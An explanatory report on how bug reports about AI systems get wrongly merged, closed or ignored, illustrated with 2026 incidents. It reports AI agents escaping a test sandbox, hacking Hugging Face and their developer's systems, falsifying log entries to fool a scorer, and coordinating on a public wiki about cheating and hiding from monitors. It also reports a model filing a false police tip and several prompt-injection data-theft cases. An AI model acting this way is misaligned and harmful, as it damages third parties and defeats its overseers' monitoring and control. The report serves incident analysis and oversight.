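Suppose 100 customers complain that an agent sent a file to an outside website, and a triager merges the complaints into one ticket. In 70 cases, a faulty conversion tool led the agent to look for a website to use instead. In the other 30, the agent had read a web page with hidden instructions to send the file to an attacker. Engineers look into a few complaints, find the faulty tool, repair it and close the ticket as fixed.

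The 30 customers affected by cause B still have a problem, and it is the more dangerous of the two. The developer might even tell them that it has solved the problem. If complaints had been arriving at a steady rate, they would fall by 70%. That would look like a successful repair, and the team could easily dismiss the remaining complaints as background noise.

Even careful engineers can miss cause B. If they investigate three complaints chosen at random, there is a 34% chance that all three have cause A. They would do better to rerun the requests from ten randomly chosen complaints after the repair, because there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the ten has cause B.

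But if the hidden instructions work in only one run in twenty, running each of the ten requests once would have about a 14% chance of revealing the remaining problem. Running each request 59 times would raise this to about 97%. A developer can automate those 590 runs, but only if it has kept the original requests and copies of the web pages.

Wrong merges may be fairly rare in ordinary software. Tian's team found that 95% of the duplicate groups they checked described a single problem, but they judged this from what people had written. Anyone reading these 100 complaints would also conclude that they described a single problem.

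The triager could instead link the 100 complaints without giving them a shared status. Engineers could then see them together while investigating, and close each one only when they had evidence that the repair worked on that complaint or similar ones.

### What the number of duplicates shows

The number of reports is also evidence of how widespread a problem is. Anthropic began investigating its models' degraded answers because complaints were increasing, long before anyone could explain the problem.

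To estimate how many people a problem affects, a developer also needs to know how many of those people report it:

people affected ≈ number of people who reported it / share of affected people who report

If 40 people report a problem with an upload and one affected person in 50 sends a report, about 2,000 people have the problem. If only one in 500 does, it's about 20,000. Developers rarely know what share of affected people send reports, but they can still learn something from a change in the number of reports if they allow for growth in the number of users.

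Suppose a developer usually gets 20 complaints a week about poor answers. If people complain independently, the weekly count will typically vary by about √20, or 4.5, so 24 complaints would be unremarkable, but 40 would almost certainly not be chance. In practice people influence one another, and a popular post about a model's decline can prompt hundreds of complaints about answers that are no worse than usual. A sudden jump is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has changed.

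It also matters who sent the reports. Bettenburg and colleagues found one Eclipse bug with 39 duplicates. A single user had filed the original and every copy within about a minute, probably as an automated test. Another bug, in which a tool used up the computer's memory, drew reports from 33 users over almost 900 days. The second bug has fewer reports but is much better evidence of a widespread problem. A single report from an integrator may also represent thousands of customers who will never contact the model's developer.

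Low numbers are harder to interpret. The bookkeeping firm's customer got the PDF and noticed nothing wrong, so even a very common upload might produce only a few reports. Some trackers, including Mozilla's, reduce the number further by showing people similar reports before they submit a new one, and someone who finds a match may leave without submitting anything. Bettenburg and colleagues recommend asking such people to add what they know to the existing report and giving them an easy way to confirm that the bug is still there. Otherwise, some will file another duplicate out of frustration, as one Eclipse user did after more than eight months.

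### "We already knew about that"

Sometimes the earlier report is in the developer's private records, so the person who sends the new one has to take the company's word that it exists. Willison (2026) describes a case from July 2026 involving the tool Claude uses to open web pages. An attacker could try to steal private data by getting Claude to add the data to a web address and visit that address. To prevent this, Anthropic allowed the tool to open only addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned.

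Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a website that told Claude to find its user's profile by clicking through an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. The clicks spelled out the user's name for whoever ran the site, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer.

Anthropic didn't pay a bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It later fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it opened.

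According to the reply Paul received, the problem was real and someone else had found it first. The reply left out what a Claude user would most want to know, such as how long Anthropic had known about the problem and when it planned to fix it. Paul also couldn't check whether the internal record described the same attack or just a general worry about links.

Anthropic's claim is plausible. Willison had noted in September 2025 that, according to the documentation for the developer version of the tool, Claude could open addresses found in earlier pages. He also noted that the documentation included a warning of a "residual risk". But Anthropic could have known that the rule carried some risk without knowing that a website could use it to spell out someone's name. Either way, the vulnerability was still unfixed when Paul carried out his attack.

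A company has good reasons not to pay for reports of a flaw it has already found. Bounties normally reward the first person to report a flaw, and paying everyone who came later would encourage people to share their findings and submit them repeatedly. But a report of a known flaw should usually raise its priority for repair, because if an outsider found it independently, attackers probably can too. The reporter may also need to know whether another company's product has the same flaw and whether anyone has warned that company.

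"Known" can also refer to a whole category of problems. In August 2025, the security company Zenity showed that a malicious support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak secret login tokens. Its developer replied, "This is a known issue", and advised users to review the outside servers they connected to Cursor. The known issue was the general risk, which the company left users to manage.

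Google's bounty page for Antigravity, another coding tool, listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in November 2025. Google said it was working on a fix, but reports of the problem couldn't earn a reward. Researchers had found at least two ways to steal the data. One sent it to a website that Antigravity's browser was allowed to visit by default, and the other hid it in the address of an image. Google could block the first method, but not the second, by removing that website from the default list. Reports of the two methods are duplicates only if the same fix would stop both.

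## Why are reports closed while the problem is still there?

Besides being wrongly merged, a report of a real problem may be closed because developers decide that fixing the problem isn't worth the effort or because they can't reproduce it. They may also let a program close the report after a few weeks without comments. The label on the report doesn't always show which of these happened.

### "Won't fix"

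For *Won't We Fix this Issue?*, Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo (2019) collected 6,330 closed issues from 279 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An issue is an entry in a project's tracker, such as a bug report, a feature request or a question. Developers had labelled 1,844 of the 6,330 issues "wontfix" or something similar. The researchers chose projects written mainly in the programming language C#, partly because they expected developers on those projects to turn down many outsiders' reports.

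Two of the researchers read 667 of the "wontfix" issues and sorted them by the reason developers gave for closing them. More than half (53.7%) asked for features or enhancements, most of which the developers considered unnecessary or had already added. Another 21.4% described something that developers said wasn't a bug. Only 63 issues (9.4%) reported bugs that the developers accepted as real. The developers judged about half of these impossible or too much work to fix and about a quarter not critical. They said they would fix most of the others later, although bugs are easier to overlook once their reports are closed.

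Developers therefore usually mark an issue "won't fix" in reply to a request, not because they have decided to leave a fault unfixed. But only about 194 of the 667 issues began as bug reports, so real bugs could make up as much as a third of those reports. The researchers also relied on the developers' explanations and didn't test whether the rejected bugs existed. A single project accounted for 42% of the issues, and its developers may not be typical.

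Panichella and colleagues also trained a model to predict from an issue's title and description whether developers would label it "wontfix". Its average precision and recall were about 90%, rising to about 93% in a second test with more training data. These averages include issues not labelled "wontfix", which were more common and easier to classify. In the first test, the model missed 233 of the 935 "wontfix" issues, or about one in four. It relied mostly on words typical of feature requests, such as "make", "change" and "provide", so it may do worse on reports of faults. Its predictions also don't show whether developers should have labelled an issue "wontfix".

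A decision not to fix a real problem can be reasonable. The developer of the bookkeeping assistant's model might decide against fixing the upload problem because a new model is due in a month. But the firm's customers would remain exposed until then, and the firm could protect them only if the developer told it about the decision.

### "Cannot reproduce"

Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, examined 188,319 reports from five open-source trackers and one company that makes mobile apps, after removing duplicates and invalid reports. Developers had marked 17% of the 188,319 as non-reproducible at least once, with shares ranging from 4% at the company to 28% in Firefox.

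The paper gives the example of someone who reported a vulnerability that let anyone post on other people's Facebook walls. Facebook's engineers replied that the report lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the problem, and took no action. The person then demonstrated that the vulnerability was real.

The researchers read 1,643 of the reports to find out why developers couldn't reproduce the bugs. Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2022), in *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce*, later did the same for 576 newer reports from Firefox and Eclipse. The table compares the causes that appear in both studies, though their definitions don't match exactly.

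| Why developers couldn't reproduce the bug | Six trackers (Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues) | Firefox (Rahman and colleagues) | Eclipse (Rahman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a duplicate, or another change had probably fixed it | 45% | 27% | 31% |
| The reporter had different software, hardware or settings | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| The report lacked information | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| The reporter expected the software to work differently | 12% | 5% | 9% |
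| The bug happened only some of the time | 3% | 26% | 3% |

Many of these closures did no harm because the problem was already gone. The difference most relevant to AI is in intermittent bugs (last row), which were rare in most of the data but accounted for about a quarter of the Firefox reports in the newer study. An AI model's behaviour varies from run to run, so its developer should probably expect a pattern closer to Firefox's.

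In the older study, developers later marked only 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 120 of those fixed reports and found that about two-thirds had led to a code change. So developers eventually reproduced and repaired about 2% of all the bugs they had once marked as non-reproducible.

They may still have been wrong about some of the other 98%. Missing information and differences in the reporter's setup explain 38% of the sampled reports, and many of those reporters probably had a real problem. Some of the problems may have come from other companies' software, but others may have been bugs that nobody investigated further. The app company later fixed 17% of its non-reproducible reports, compared with 1% to 9% in the open-source projects. The researchers suggest that a company tries harder because it has more at stake.

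Developers can reproduce a bug on a later attempt when the reporter supplies more detail. An Eclipse developer could not reproduce a bug until the reporter described it more precisely. The developer had to click the "Apply" button several times. Saha and Chaparro describe a Firefox bug that drew an unwanted border around buttons, which developers reproduced only after several attempts and a request for more information.

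### How many clean runs are enough?

If a behaviour appears with probability *r* on each of *n* independent runs, the chance that every run misses it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At *r* = 2%, five runs will miss the problem about 90% of the time, since 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

For a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, the triager needs enough runs to bring (1 − *r*)ⁿ down to 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*)

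When *r* is small, this is roughly 3/*r*.

| How often the model misbehaves | Chance that five runs all look fine | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 2% | 90% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | about 3,000 |

Five runs can reveal a common problem but will probably miss a rare one. Suppose a triager thinks a report has a 50% chance of being true, and that the problem, if real, would appear in 2% of runs. After five clean runs, the chance that the report is true is still 47%. After 149 clean runs, it falls to about 5%.

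Running the model is often cheap. At 20 cents a run, 149 runs cost about $30 and 3,000 cost $600. Checking the results can cost much more. A program can search network logs for an unexpected upload, but someone may have to read every answer to find one that subtly manipulates the user.

The runs also have to be independent. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and a triager who turns the randomness off to get consistent results may see nearly the same answer 149 times, which is little better than running the model once.

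More runs won't help if the triager is testing a different system from the reporter's. The probability *r* depends on the model version, system prompt and conversation history, so it can be high in the reporter's setup but zero in the triager's.

The developer may have updated the model since the customer saw the problem. If the new version passes a test, that doesn't show the old one was safe, and some integrators may still be using the old one. The system prompt can also affect whether the problem appears. If the bookkeeping firm's instructions tell the agent always to deliver a PDF, the agent may use an outside website whenever its own converter fails. Without that instruction, it might tell the user that the conversion failed.

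Triagers can easily overlook conversation history because they tend to start with a fresh session. The caching bug in Anthropic's coding agent appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so someone who opened a new session and typed the user's request would not have seen it. Some histories are also private. Rahman and colleagues point out that a Firefox developer without a Netflix account may be unable to reproduce a bug on Netflix. An AI developer has the same difficulty when a problem depends on a customer's confidential files.

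If *q* is the probability that the triager's setup matches the reporter's in every way that matters, and the problem never appears in other setups, then:

chance of seeing the problem = *q* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ)

With a 50% chance of a match, 149 runs at *r* = 2% give only about a 48% chance of seeing the problem, and more runs cannot raise that chance above 50%. The triager would do better to ask for the firm's system prompt and logs. A report closed as "cannot reproduce" is much easier to reassess if the triager has recorded the number of runs and the setup.

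### Closed because nobody replied

Some reports close without anyone making a decision. When Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues collected their data, Firefox's tracker posted an automated message on reports that had gone a long time without a comment. According to the message, reports rarely led to a fix if no second user had confirmed them within three months. If nothing changed in the next two weeks, the tracker marked the report as non-reproducible, even if nobody had tried to reproduce it.

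Many GitHub projects use Stale bot, a program that labels inactive issues and closes them if nobody responds. By default, it applies the label "wontfix" after 60 days without activity and closes the issue seven days later. *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, by Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, examined the bot's settings in 765 projects. Among projects that used the same settings for issues and proposed code changes, about 42% kept the default label. In those projects, an issue labeled "wontfix" may only have been inactive, even though the label suggests that someone decided not to fix it.

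The default settings exempt issues labelled "security", and 61% of the same group of projects had this exemption, while only about 18% exempted bugs. The security exemption protects a report only after someone has recognised it as a security problem, and people had missed more than three-quarters of the security reports in Chromium. A report that a model is deceiving users probably wouldn't have the label either.

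Maintainers can introduce the bot more carefully. The SaltStack project started with a limit of more than 1,000 days and lowered it in small steps over seven months, so that people wouldn't have to check thousands of old issues at once. By the end of 2018, the bot had closed more than 3,500 issues there.

The best evidence about the bot's effects concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. In *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023) compared 20 large projects in the years before and after they adopted the bot, and estimated what would have happened if the earlier trends had continued.

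In the first month, the projects closed 15% more pull requests without accepting them, as the bot cleared out old ones. Over the first year, accepted pull requests got their first review 21% sooner than expected from the earlier trend. But the projects accepted 24% fewer pull requests and had 14% fewer active contributors each month. The bot also intervened more often in newcomers' work. The number of comments didn't change significantly, although the bot's reminders are meant to revive neglected discussions.

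The study had no comparison group of similar projects without the bot. Some projects may have adopted the bot because they were already short of volunteers, which could also explain the later decline. Pull requests also differ from bug reports, since the contributor has already done some of the work. Still, the results suggest that the bot saves reviewers time and may drive some people away. Losing contributors matters to a safety team because someone who has had one report closed automatically may not send another.

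A similar problem appears in software for building AI models. *Software issues report for bug fixing process* (Adekunle, Dong and Yang, 2023) examined 16,921 issues from six machine-learning libraries. Most closed issues in TensorFlow were still marked as awaiting a response. The first response came after about two days on average, so slow first replies don't explain this. Developers may have solved some of these problems without updating the status. Most closed issues in Caffe and Theano were unresolved, while most in Keras and Scikit-learn were resolved. These issues concerned the libraries' code, not the behaviour of models built with them.

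### What reopened reports reveal

Developers sometimes realize they closed a report too early and reopen it. In four projects from the Eclipse family, they reopened about 6% to 10% of bugs. Panichella and colleagues cite a reopening rate of less than 9% for bugs that developers had closed without fixing. The rate can look higher in data researchers selected for a particular purpose. *Developer Prioritization in Bug Repositories* (2017) describes an Eclipse dataset in which developers had reopened 246 of 1,530 bugs (16%), but those bugs were a small selection from the project's first 300,000.

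Shihab, Ihara and colleagues (2010) found in *Predicting Re-opened Bugs* that reopened bugs in version 3.0 of the Eclipse Platform took an average of 371 days to resolve, compared with 149 days for other bugs. Some of the difference is probably because difficult bugs are more likely to be reopened. The best predictors of reopening were the words in the report and its comments, the time developers had taken over the first fix, and the part of the program that contained the bug. The researchers' model found 84.5% of the reopened bugs, and 62.9% of the bugs it flagged had been reopened. A developer could use a model like this to choose which closed reports to check again.

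*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2012) uses the same Microsoft survey as Guo and Zimmermann. In it, employees explained why a bug might reopen several times before someone fixed it. The largest group of answers concerned bugs that were hard to reproduce. One employee said that developers tend to make a quick attempt at first and "pay more attention the second time".

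Other employees described developers who misunderstood the cause. A developer might fix a fault that resembled the customer's and learn later that the customer had a different one. Some reports contained too little information, and some bugs became more important as more customers ran into them. Fixed bugs could also return after later changes to the software.

One employee described a bug that developers closed twice before fixing it. They first closed it because they couldn't reproduce it, and it was reopened when someone found a way to. They then closed it as "won't fix" because they decided it affected too few customers, and finally fixed it after a customer ran into it. The survey covered only bugs that developers eventually fixed, so it gives no count of similar bugs that stayed closed.

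The reopening rate probably understates how often developers wrongly close reports. Before a report reopens, someone has to notice that the problem is still there, find out that the report was closed, and object, possibly with new evidence. The developer then has to accept the objection. Suppose a developer wrongly closes 200 of 1,000 reports. If half the reporters notice, half of those object, and the developer accepts 60% of the objections, only 30 reports will reopen. That is a reopening rate of 3%, although 20% of the reports were wrongly closed.

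At Microsoft, the person who opened a bug usually approved the resolution before the bug closed, which was a useful safeguard. Someone who presses a thumbs-down button never gets that opportunity. Reporters who persist can sometimes get a closure reversed. Anthropic closed a report about the Claude Files API within an hour, then reversed that decision after Rehberger objected and published the weakness. Most customers wouldn't do that much. They may give up or file a new report, and the tracker won't count either as a reopening.

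Reports of problems that users can't see, such as the bookkeeping assistant's upload, are the least likely to be reopened. A low reopening rate may therefore be least reliable as a sign that the most important problems were fixed. The rate can also fall because a developer has made it harder to object to a report being closed.

Developers may also reopen a correctly closed report because a later change broke the fix or because their priorities changed. The reopening rate therefore isn't a strict minimum for the rate of mistaken closures. Retesting a random sample of closed reports would give a better estimate.

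### The case for closing reports

Closing reports has advantages for a team that receives more than it can investigate. Suppose a team receives 100 reports a week and has time for 60. If it leaves the rest open, more than 2,000 will be waiting after a year, and the team will still investigate only 60 a week. A serious report among those 2,000 protects nobody while it waits, and it may do harm if the person who sent it assumes that someone is working on the problem. If the developer promptly declined to investigate the upload, the bookkeeping firm could block outside websites itself.

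In *Enabling a stale issue bot on my GitHub repositories*, Geerling gives a maintainer's reasons for using one. Many people open an issue and never return, even after Geerling has spent half an hour writing a thorough reply. Large backlogs also make it harder to find the work that matters. According to Khatoonabadi and colleagues, the DefinitelyTyped project declared "bankruptcy" in June 2016 and closed every unresolved pull request from before May of that year.

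In *GitHub stale bot considered harmful*, DeVault (2021), who discloses working for a GitHub competitor, strongly opposes automatic closure. Critics of the bot argue that it leads to duplicate reports, scattered information and frustrated contributors, even though it seems helpful at first. A duplicate may also lack the evidence that people had added to the original report.

Part of the disagreement is about what an issue tracker is for. A participant in *Decision needed*, a discussion on the Python programming language's forum, described two views. If the tracker records anything someone thinks might be a problem, issues should stay open. If it lists what the maintainers consider actual problems, they should close issues the reporter has abandoned. A safety team needs both a full record and a short list of current work, and it can have both by giving postponed reports their own status instead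 of marking them as resolved.

A shortage of time also doesn't fully explain how projects use automatic closure. Among the 20 projects that Khatoonabadi and colleagues studied, those with larger backlogs didn't use the bot more heavily. Solana, a blockchain project, had only 27 open pull requests when it adopted the bot, which then closed about 30% of open pull requests each month. Nixpkgs, a package collection, had 2,054 and set the bot to label inactive pull requests but not close them.

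A team that can't investigate every report still has to choose which ones to set aside, and inactivity is a poor way to choose. It measures how long ago someone last commented, not how much harm the problem could do. The bookkeeping firm's report might get no comments for 60 days only because the firm is waiting for the developer to reply.

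## How were early warnings lost inside AI labs in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI labs rarely publish the warnings they receive, but OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in August, describes three occasions when staff had seen part of the problem in the seven weeks before the breach.

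### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

Most of the agents in the breach were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and agents in earlier training runs had already turned it into a message board. The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent asked others for a file it couldn't find. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

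| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they had seen | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | Not public |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Suspicious scanning of the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | The run didn't need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Incident responders and their leaders | A crashed server, with signs of an intruder in control of it | Rebuild the server, then restart the evaluations |
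| 17 July | Staff who had learned of Hugging Face's announcement | A breach at a company whose services OpenAI used | Ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Incident responders | Unusual activity on internal accounts, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Stop the runs and tell Hugging Face |

OpenAI hasn't named the team that noticed the agents in May or explained what the team did next, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a triager dismissed the warning or never received it. The team may have filed a report that someone ranked low, or it may have only discussed the matter in a chat channel.

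The warning of 27 June did reach people whose job was to respond. A monitoring tool flagged the scanning, and the on-call staff traced it to agents that were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. Although the staff knew that the event was real and where it came from, they advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking could easily look like expected behaviour. The agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, but responders seem to have found the evidence only in July.

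Heavy activity by the agents brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the unauthorised administrator access, opened a security incident and took the server offline. They then removed the credentials that the agents had misused, blocked the flaw that had given them control, and reported it to the server software's maker. This was a quick and sensible response to an intrusion. But the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or realise why it mattered that the agents were communicating, and OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

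Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board. It also seemed to have cut off internet access, because three early attempts to reach outside sites through the new server failed on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI learned of the breach a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer that might have been affected.

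OpenAI finally discovered the connection through an alert about a different attack. Agents had also been breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have had to learn about the breach from Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

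On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same problem separately. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

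### What outsiders found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

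Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join in, but none alerted a human. The researchers found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent called for urgent action after seeing a private key in a log, but it posted the warning on the message board for other agents to read. So when OpenAI's staff missed a warning, they had no report from the agents to fall back on.

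The problem also grew much faster than most software bugs do. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. If an alert about one agent waits overnight, staff may find a large group of agents involved by morning.

Triagers would normally check a report against the logs, but about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries agents had falsified. A log might show one command when the agent had run another. The falsified entries METR found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. METR couldn't rule out subtler cases, partly because the AI agents it relied on to read most of the transcripts made mistakes.

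The agents had a strong incentive to cheat because many of their tasks were broken. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The first escape attempt that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, also began with an impossible task, in which an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open. A triager would probably treat a report of a broken test question as a minor quality problem, but it can also be a safety warning when agents are persistent.

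METR has little evidence about how OpenAI responded, because OpenAI excluded that subject from the review and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. However, METR reports in a footnote that several people at OpenAI said the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. It isn't clear whether they knew this in May or worked it out after the breach.

The account of who knew what therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), quotes two critics of the review. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access. METR acknowledges considering whether its report might discourage companies from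 inviting investigators in future, but stands by its conclusions.

Some signs were visible from outside. In September, Reuters reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to researchers who had reviewed the activity (carried by CNA as *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report had already mentioned that in May, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and used them to write to the site.

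In both the May activity and the July breach, agents that were stuck on a task used other people's Hugging Face accounts to look for help. OpenAI found no evidence that the two events were connected, and noted that the May activity came from unrelated research work. The events may have been separate, but a team that had investigated the May activity as a problem with the models' behaviour would have had good reason to expect it to happen again.

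### The German wiki

The German wiki in Nolan's article is DseWiki, a largely inactive site about programming that anyone can edit. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used it to share advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent told the others how to find a backup.

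The edits stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. Nightingale concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial, but unnamed OpenAI employees also told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story.

According to Nolan, the employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the denial, as Nolan reports it, doesn't cover executives who aren't lawyers. Nolan cites no document that would show who is right.

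OpenAI said it considered the episode misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions, and that it had already disclosed similar cases. It added that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. This defence is partly fair, since developers see many small examples of misalignment in testing and could hardly announce each one. But these agents had changed someone else's website thousands of times and left its moderators to clean up, which clearly made this an incident rather than a hazard under the usual distinction.

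The label had practical consequences. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. In the EU, Nolan notes, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't give the date. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

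It is unclear whether the wiki was a warning that OpenAI missed before the breach, because the company hasn't disclosed when it found out about it. The moderators were already deleting pages in June, but the information couldn't have helped OpenAI's staff in July if they didn't learn about the wiki until August. If they knew in June, the company restarted its evaluations despite having found agents using message boards both inside and outside its network.

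### Anthropic's October disclosures

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

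In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took little of the detectives' time. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The criticism was fair, because detectives who believed the tip could have pursued an innocent person.

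It would help to know how the two months divided between detecting the tip and reporting it. Anthropic's main failure was in monitoring if it took seven weeks to notice the tip and a few days to tell the police, but in triage if it noticed within days and spent the remaining time deciding what to do.

In early July, OpenAI repaired one server and restarted its tests. Anthropic eventually responded more broadly, removing live internet access from all its internal evaluations. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic made its decision after the Hugging Face breach had shown what could go wrong.

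### Wrong category, split knowledge or no duty to stop?

These failures have three obvious possible explanations. People may have put a warning in the wrong category, different teams may each have known only some of the facts, or the people who understood the warning may have had no authority or duty to stop the agents. The table shows how well each explanation fits.

| Warning | Wrong category | Knowledge split between teams | No authority or duty to stop |
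|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Unknown | Likely | Unknown |
| 27 June | Plausible | Likely | Plausible |
| 5–7 July | Likely | Very likely | Unlikely |
| DseWiki | Likely | Unknown | Unlikely |
| False police tip | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence for split knowledge is the strongest. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to agents that were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know the board existed. The information had not reached them from the team that saw the board in May or, apparently, from their own responders. However, OpenAI wrote this account in August, so its description of what responders found on 27 June may include details that investigators learned later.

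Misclassifying the events of early July best explains the decision to restart the evaluations. Responders treated them as a security incident, so they looked for the flaw and repaired it. They don't seem to have asked why the agents were working together or whether the agents would try again. The repair closed one route, but the agents were still looking for a way out and soon found other flaws. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The July outage needed both a security investigation and an investigation of the models.

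Leaving the behaviour uninvestigated probably made it worse. The research model that carried out most of the attack had been in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become much more common as the run went on. Training reinforces whatever earns a model a higher score, including cheating that nobody catches. Unlike an ordinary bug, a problem in a model that is still being trained can therefore get worse while its report waits in a queue.

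The evidence that staff lacked the authority to stop the runs is weaker. They took the server offline on 5 July and began stopping the runs on 19 July, so somebody clearly had the power to act. Staff may instead have had no duty to stop the runs, which fits the decision of 27 June better. The on-call staff advised that a stop wasn't required, which suggests that runs continued by default unless someone made a case against them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run.

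But stopping the run in June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July, and agents broke into Hugging Face after the evaluations resumed. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the agents were doing.

The wiki incident is a different kind of failure. If Nightingale is right, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents and stopped them, so the warning wasn't lost inside the company. But OpenAI failed to tell the public, and its decision to class the incident as misalignment explains this fairly well. If the employees' account is also true, pressure from executives explains it too, and none of the three explanations covers that.

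### How much of this is hindsight?

After a breach, it's easy to pick out the warnings that mattered. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI admits a mistake only in the second wording. The company had a legal reason to choose its words carefully, because the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed it about the breach that week.

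OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its on-call staff handled in June or how many turned out to be harmless. A company that tests its models' hacking skills probably gets a lot of alerts about hacking. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. So the Hugging Face breach was part of a wider pattern. METR counted incidents rather than alerts, so its figure doesn't show how often an alert leads to an incident.

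An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that one evaluation run in 1,000 would lead to a serious breach if nobody stopped it, and that an alert like the one on 27 June appears in 90% of those runs but also in 10% of harmless ones. Then:

chance of a breach after an alert = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of these alerts would be false alarms, and staff who had handled dozens would struggle to take the next one seriously. But if a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a breach costing $20 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.25%. The staff should therefore pause the run.

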